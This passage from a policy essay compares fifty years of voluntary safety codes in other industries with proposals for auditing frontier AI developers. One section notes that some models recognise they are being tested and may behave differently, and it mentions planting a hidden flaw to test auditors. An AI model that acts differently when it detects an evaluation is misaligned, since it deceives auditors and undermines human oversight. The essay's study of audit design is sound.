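The two accounts are partly compatible. A company has good reasons to control sensitive information, especially when thieves want its model weights, and an employee can break a sound rule while doing useful work. Without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, outsiders cannot tell whether the rules were reasonable or whether OpenAI applied them fairly.

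The effect on other employees may not depend on who was right. An outside evaluator relies on staff to explain what the records mean and where to look next. If staff think a badly judged message to the evaluator could get them fired, they will say less, and the evaluator may not notice what it is missing. Boeing's delegated engineers were formally independent but still worried about what would happen if they reported that managers had pressured them. The accord calls on companies to "empower" an internal team but includes no protection for its members and no rule about what they may tell the external auditor. The companies could settle both points in the minimum standards due by January 31.

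## What a voluntary code for frontier AI would need

The six companies that signed the White House accord have until January 31 to write their minimum standards, and they can draw on fifty years of other industries' experience. The table compares the earlier cases with AI schemes. It includes the Gujarat audits, although they were compulsory, because they provide the best evidence on how to pay testers.

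| Case | Code | Tester | Who paid the tester | Who saw results | Consequence of failing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | INPO standards | INPO | All utilities | Chief executives, insurer | Peer pressure, dearer insurance | Far better operation, INPO's share unknown |
| Severe accidents, Japan | Ministry's 1992 request | Operators | Operators | Operators, ministry | None | Plans failed at Fukushima |
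| Severe accidents, US | Industry guidelines | No routine government check until after 2011 | – | Public, in 2011 | None | All plants had guidelines, 61% used them in drills |
| Airline reporting | Disclosure programmes | Airlines, unions, FAA | Airlines, FAA | Airlines, FAA | Little or none if the firm fixes the fault | Fewer deaths, but missed warnings at Reagan airport |
| Boeing | 2015 safety management pledge | Boeing, FAA | Boeing, FAA | Boeing, FAA | Up to $24 million | Many staff could not explain the system |
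| US medical devices | Consensus standards | Private laboratories | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, then FDA | FDA rejects the data | Some laboratories invented results |
| PIP implants | EU rules and standards | TÜV Rheinland | PIP | PIP, TÜV | Loss of certificate | Fraud lasted over seven years |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Six industry codes | Companies | Companies | Trade association | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | No cut in pollution, probably fewer accidents |
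| Gujarat after reform | Legal pollution limits | Randomly assigned auditors | Central fund | Factory, regulator | Possible closure | 28% less pollution |
| Emergency braking | 2016 pledge | Regulator and insurers' institute tracked progress | Government, insurers | Public | Embarrassment | All 20 carmakers reached the target |
| AI pledges of 2023 | Eight commitments | Nobody | – | Public, from company documents | None | Average score of 53% |
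| AI testing agreements | No shared code | CAISI, British institute | Governments | Developer, sometimes the public | None | Developers fixed some serious flaws |
| White House accord | One-page commitment | Auditor the company hires | Probably the company | Board committee | None announced | Too early to tell |

Testers who depended on a single client did badly in these cases. But investigators looked closely at PIP and the Chinese laboratories because something had already gone wrong, so the table probably exaggerates how often such testers fail.

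### Companies that suffer for each other's accidents

After Three Mile Island, every American nuclear utility had reason to care how the others ran their plants. Chemical companies also shared a bad reputation after Bhopal, yet their voluntary code, Responsible Care, did not cut its members' pollution. A shared reputation seems more effective at getting companies to sign a code than at making them follow it.

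AI developers are partly in the nuclear utilities' position. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, warns of an "AI Three Mile Island" that would damage the whole industry's reputation. But AI companies compete for the same customers, which the utilities of 1979 mostly did not, so a modest accident at one company might bring its rivals business. Each company would have a more direct interest in the others' safety if a serious incident at one led to compulsory checks at all of them.

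### A regulator able to stop the work

INPO could not get Peach Bottom's managers replaced until the NRC had shut down the plant. Carmakers kept their pledge to install automatic emergency braking without a comparable threat, but the equipment was already getting cheaper. A regulator must also be willing to use its power, and the FAA was not willing to do so with Southwest.

Frontier AI meets this condition only partly, and only in Europe, where the AI Office can take a model off the market but may have no authority over experiments. No American agency has a general power to stop the release of a model or an experiment on safety grounds. Congress or a state legislature would have to create that power.

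### Expert testers with deep access

The engineers INPO borrows from utilities know the work as well as the people they inspect, but their expertise did not prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse. Expertise is also of little use without up-to-date information, which the FAA's engineers did not have about MCAS.

CAISI and the British institute have the skill to find flaws that developers miss, but they see only what developers agree to show them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and examine a model's internal workings, the training process, governance records and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic has moved in this direction by admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Its chief executive says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that this work has begun. A legal right of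 access would let evaluators publish a harsh report without the risk of being refused access next time.

Finding enough auditors will be difficult. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for anyone moving between a developer and an auditor. INPO instead takes staff on loan. Cooling-off periods would make auditors more independent, but they would also keep out many people who best understand how companies train frontier models.

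### Tests that measure the danger itself

BP and Bear Stearns both did well on measures that missed the real danger. The braking pledge had a more relevant test, which measured whether a car on a test track slowed down or hit the target. INPO relies on experienced people's judgement of a whole plant rather than on any single test.

Hacking tests come closest to this standard in AI, because a model can attack a realistic practice target. In biology, testers have to use questions, computer tasks and harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. There is no agreed test for whether a model would escape human control. Developers could improve testing by checking the testers themselves, as Braithwaite's drug company manager did. For example, a developer could train a model with a hidden flaw and see whether the auditor finds it.

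Keeping test questions secret helps, but it doesn't guarantee that scores reflect real performance. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI providers, a regulator, funders and 51 groups of customers. When the evaluator hid its questions and how it weighted different abilities, scores moved closer to what customers experienced on most tests, but further away on a few. The simulation was about customer satisfaction and can only suggest ideas for real-world studies, but it is a reason to check whether a classified benchmark predicts actual harm.

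### Testers the company does not choose and pay alone

Gujarat provides the strongest evidence for this condition, and PIP's certifier fits the same pattern. A government salary does not guarantee strictness, since the FAA's inspector in the Southwest case had one and was still lenient. INPO shows that industry money can support strict inspection if every company pays and no company can pick its own inspector.

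The government institutes meet this condition, but the accord does not. With only six signatories, a common fund would be easy to run. Each company could pay according to its revenue, an independent body could assign the auditors, and CAISI could repeat a sample of their tests without warning. Anthropic proposed part of this in June 2026, calling for evaluators with no financial ties to the developer and a system to rate and assign them to prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The six companies could include such a system in their January standards without waiting for Congress.

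### A cost for failing

Poor INPO grades raise a utility's insurance premiums, and the FAA limited Boeing's production after the door plug accident. But Short and Toffel's finding about promises made under threat suggests that punishment cannot replace routine inspection.

The accord has no penalties. The EU's AI Act allows heavy fines, but California's frontier AI law, SB 53, caps them at $1 million per violation, which a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in within an hour. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI companies they buy from. Losing a large government contract would cost a company more than California's fine, and agencies could require the audits without a new regulator.

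### Protected reporting that someone acts on

American pilots report their mistakes because the rules protect them, but at Reagan airport the FAA did not act on the warnings it received. A reporting system needs to protect people who report mistakes or hazards and give somebody a duty to respond.

AI has parts of such a system. The European Commission has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and the Super Intelligence Force wants companies to report incidents immediately. SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to California's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. It does not protect reports to private evaluators such as METR, the kind of communication at issue in OpenAI's dismissals.

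CAISI would be a natural counterpart to NASA in the airline system, because it has technical staff and no power to punish. Companies that report an unintentional breach within ten days could receive a reduced penalty, as pilots do. To avoid repeating the FAA's mistake, CAISI would also have to publish what each company did about the hazard, or why it did nothing.

### Newcomers included

Most of the nuclear start-ups in the Energy Department's pilot programme had not joined INPO, although they had the least experience. The FDA's improvement programme for factories also leaves out troubled sites. The frontier AI accord has the same weakness because it covers six companies but not Microsoft, Amazon or any foreign developer. European law, by contrast, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe.

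Laws have to define which companies they cover. In October, the White House adviser David Sacks criticised a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier. He said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He has a point, because computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold catches smaller companies each year. SB 53 deals with this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers that exceed 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

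Brundage and colleagues instead define frontier AI as anything no more than a year behind the best, so the threshold moves as the technology improves. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous after better models appear, and by then a much smaller company may be able to build one like it. The code could exempt small developers from most paperwork but still require them to test for the few most dangerous abilities.

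### Where AI differs from reactors and aircraft

Frontier AI differs from the other industries in ways that make every condition harder to meet. INPO can visit a power station every two years because the reactor changes little between visits. An AI model may change within months, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A new release or a serious incident would prompt another review.

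A test can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it cannot prove that the model is unable to, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way. Some models also write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested, and may behave differently as a result. PIP's staff had to hide the wrong gel before an audit, whereas a model that recognises an audit could mislead the auditor even if its developer was honest. Testers can make their tests resemble ordinary work and compare the results with records of real use, but they cannot be sure that the model did not recognise the test.

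Inspecting six AI companies is much easier than inspecting thousands of chemical plants. But the companies are rivals, and each may fear that caution will make it fall behind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns of a commercial "race to the bottom". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model of technology races in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In that model, safety work can increase the risk if it encourages companies to release immature systems sooner. Audits could also increase the risk if companies treated a pass as permission to hurry.

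Foreign and open-weight developers are a harder problem. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies, so testing has to happen before the weights are published. An American code cannot require a Chinese company to do this testing. Governments could use their control of advanced chips as leverage, an idea Hatz found in the 43 works she reviewed. She argues that nuclear history is useful even where AI differs, partly because it can show which policies will not transfer.

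Competition law also limits what companies can agree on. A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asks all frontier developers to negotiate a shared framework for slowing down, which third parties could verify. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes the opposing view, that suspending antitrust law would let AI companies "form a cartel". Sharing a list of known hazards should raise fewer problems than agreeing on release dates, since delays can keep prices high. Companies can ask the US Justice Department to review a proposed agreement, and Congress could pass a narrow exemption for government-supervised safety work.

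### Audits graded by depth

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that would show how much an auditor had taken on trust. At level 1, the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's statements and assesses the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

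They recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading developers. PIP's patients would have learned from a label like this how little the CE mark covered. The companies in the accord could state which level they are paying for when they announce their auditors.

A high level means that the audit was thorough, not that the company passed it, so a developer could advertise a level 2 audit that found serious problems. The levels also do not oblige anyone to act on the findings. For quality control, Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the American body that inspects the accountants of public companies. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations would probably get more work if companies adopted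 the paper's advice.

### Public testers for the most sensitive work

Stein and colleagues would divide the work according to how dangerous and secret it is. In a black-box test, the tester gives the model inputs and reads its outputs, as a customer can. In a white-box test, the tester also examines the model's inner workings. Grey-box tests fall between the two. Public bodies would take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need inside access. Under public supervision, private auditors could do much of the black-box testing and check companies' security and governance.

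This fits what CAISI and the British institute already do well. But Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff, far more than the European AI Office's safety unit has. Governments would have to compete with some of the world's richest companies to hire them. Stein and colleagues suggest combining public money with industry fees, which could pay for better salaries.

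The June order also creates a political risk because it lets an intelligence agency decide which models count as dangerous, and that agency might want to use a model's hacking skills itself. An independent board could reduce this risk. Stein and colleagues also ask developers to commit in advance to what they will do after particular results. A promise to delay release if a model exceeds a stated threshold would be much easier to check than a general promise of caution.

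### Government-licensed private verifiers

Governments could instead license private organisations to test frontier models and require developers to use one of these organisations. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, proposed a market of this kind in 2023. The government would set the safety outcomes, and licensed firms would compete to find good ways to achieve them. This would avoid putting a single test into law and might attract experts who would not take a government salary.

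Europe's notified bodies work much the same way, and one of them certified PIP. A licence therefore isn't enough if companies can choose the most lenient verifier. But if governments licensed only a few good verifiers, AI companies could face a queue like the one for European device certificates.

The institutions do not exist yet either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a plan that OpenAI published in June. It found that OpenAI had specified how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it had specified the thresholds, measurements and assessors the federal system would depend on. If Congress adopted such a plan as written, state protections could disappear before the federal system worked.

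### Insurance, with an institute to inspect

Trout wants the government to make frontier developers insure themselves against catastrophes. He starts from the fact that a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $200 million. A safeguard that costs $300 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected damage but save the company only $100 million, so the company wouldn't buy it. An insurer responsible for the full $100 billion could cut the company's premium by $500 million if it had the safeguard, and the company would then buy it.

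Insurance can also make companies careless, because someone else will pay for an accident. Competing insurers sometimes make this worse by underpricing risk to win customers. Trout therefore recommends a single specialised insurer to cover only catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual that the developers own together. He would not let a company meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns. A mutual would still need to know which members were safe, so an institute like INPO could inspect and grade them.

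The main difficulty is pricing insurance for accidents that have never happened. A mutual with six members might also lack the money to cover a catastrophe, and some disasters would be too large for any insurer. Insurance would be most useful for large but survivable accidents, such as a model shutting down hospital computers across a country. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he says it did not fund the research.

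### State laws such as SB 53

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, turned several of the companies' promises into law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report on the risks of new models before release and tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days. New York has passed a similar law.

These laws make a false safety claim punishable, which the 2023 pledges did not. But SB 53 does not require an outside audit or let California block a model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes going further than both states by requiring regular reports on a developer's overall risks and a published review by an independent evaluator. State laws can differ, which raises costs for companies, but they let legislators try out rules before Congress settles on one. Because there are few companies and California is important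 to them, a good state law could affect the whole industry.

### Amodei's outline

Amodei's November essay sets out principles for a much stronger law:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
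- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to help build its successors.
- A qualified agency would hold back models that reached certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares the embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. He says the blocking powers come close to requiring a licence to train. The outline would meet more of the conditions than any scheme now in force in the United States, but it would need an agency with the staff and the courage to use those powers.

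Some critics think it is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the testing and the evaluators but wants a pause in AI research while governments negotiate an international deal. In his group's model, a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, though this forecast is very uncertain. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate and imagines six more generations of models before the greatest danger. At 14 days each, the waits would total 12 weeks.

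Sacks makes the opposite complaint. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he called the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb fixed costs that start-ups cannot. He is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.2% of revenue at a company with $10 billion and 40% at one with $50 million. That is a reason to exempt small companies from most of the duties, but it doesn't show that large ones should have none.

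Other parts of the outline don't fit the charge well. A company that wanted federal law to protect it would ask Congress to override state laws and limit lawsuits, but *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with the law should not protect companies from liability. Anthropic still has an interest in rules that suit its own methods, so other companies and independent experts should help draft the details.

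### The case for staying voluntary

Voluntary codes can start immediately and change when the technology does. A law can also preserve a bad rule, as happened when the Interior Department adopted the oil industry's weak standards. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports Sacks's argument that AI companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that he is partly right. Parekh notes that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic delayed training its next model for six weeks.

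A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not. Short delays may also achieve little. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week delay had an effect of two or three days because the company's other research continued, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Supporters of light regulation also fear that Congress will go too far. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) attacks a September bill as a plan for comprehensive government control of AI and advanced computing. But a law that gives inspectors access and requires companies to report incidents would be far more modest than a ban.

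### The case for going straight to law

Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Japan's experience supports him, because its voluntary policy on severe nuclear accidents lasted 19 years and changed only after Fukushima. Frontier AI is developing much faster than nuclear power, and a company that rejects the accord can still build the most dangerous model.

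Legislators could act before the tests are perfect by putting into law the requirements that depend least on the technology, such as access for evaluators, protection for staff, incident reports and the power to stop dangerous work. A code could then set out the tests and change as testers learn more. The FDA's use of consensus standards and the European AI code already work roughly like this. Such a law would need limits, because an agency that could stop a training run might use that power to punish a company for political reasons. Published criteria and a quick appeal to a court would help.

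Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill must survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a federal law will probably need Trump's support. He might ask Congress to override state laws in return. If Congress agreed without creating equally strong federal duties, Americans would have less protection than SB 53 gives them now.
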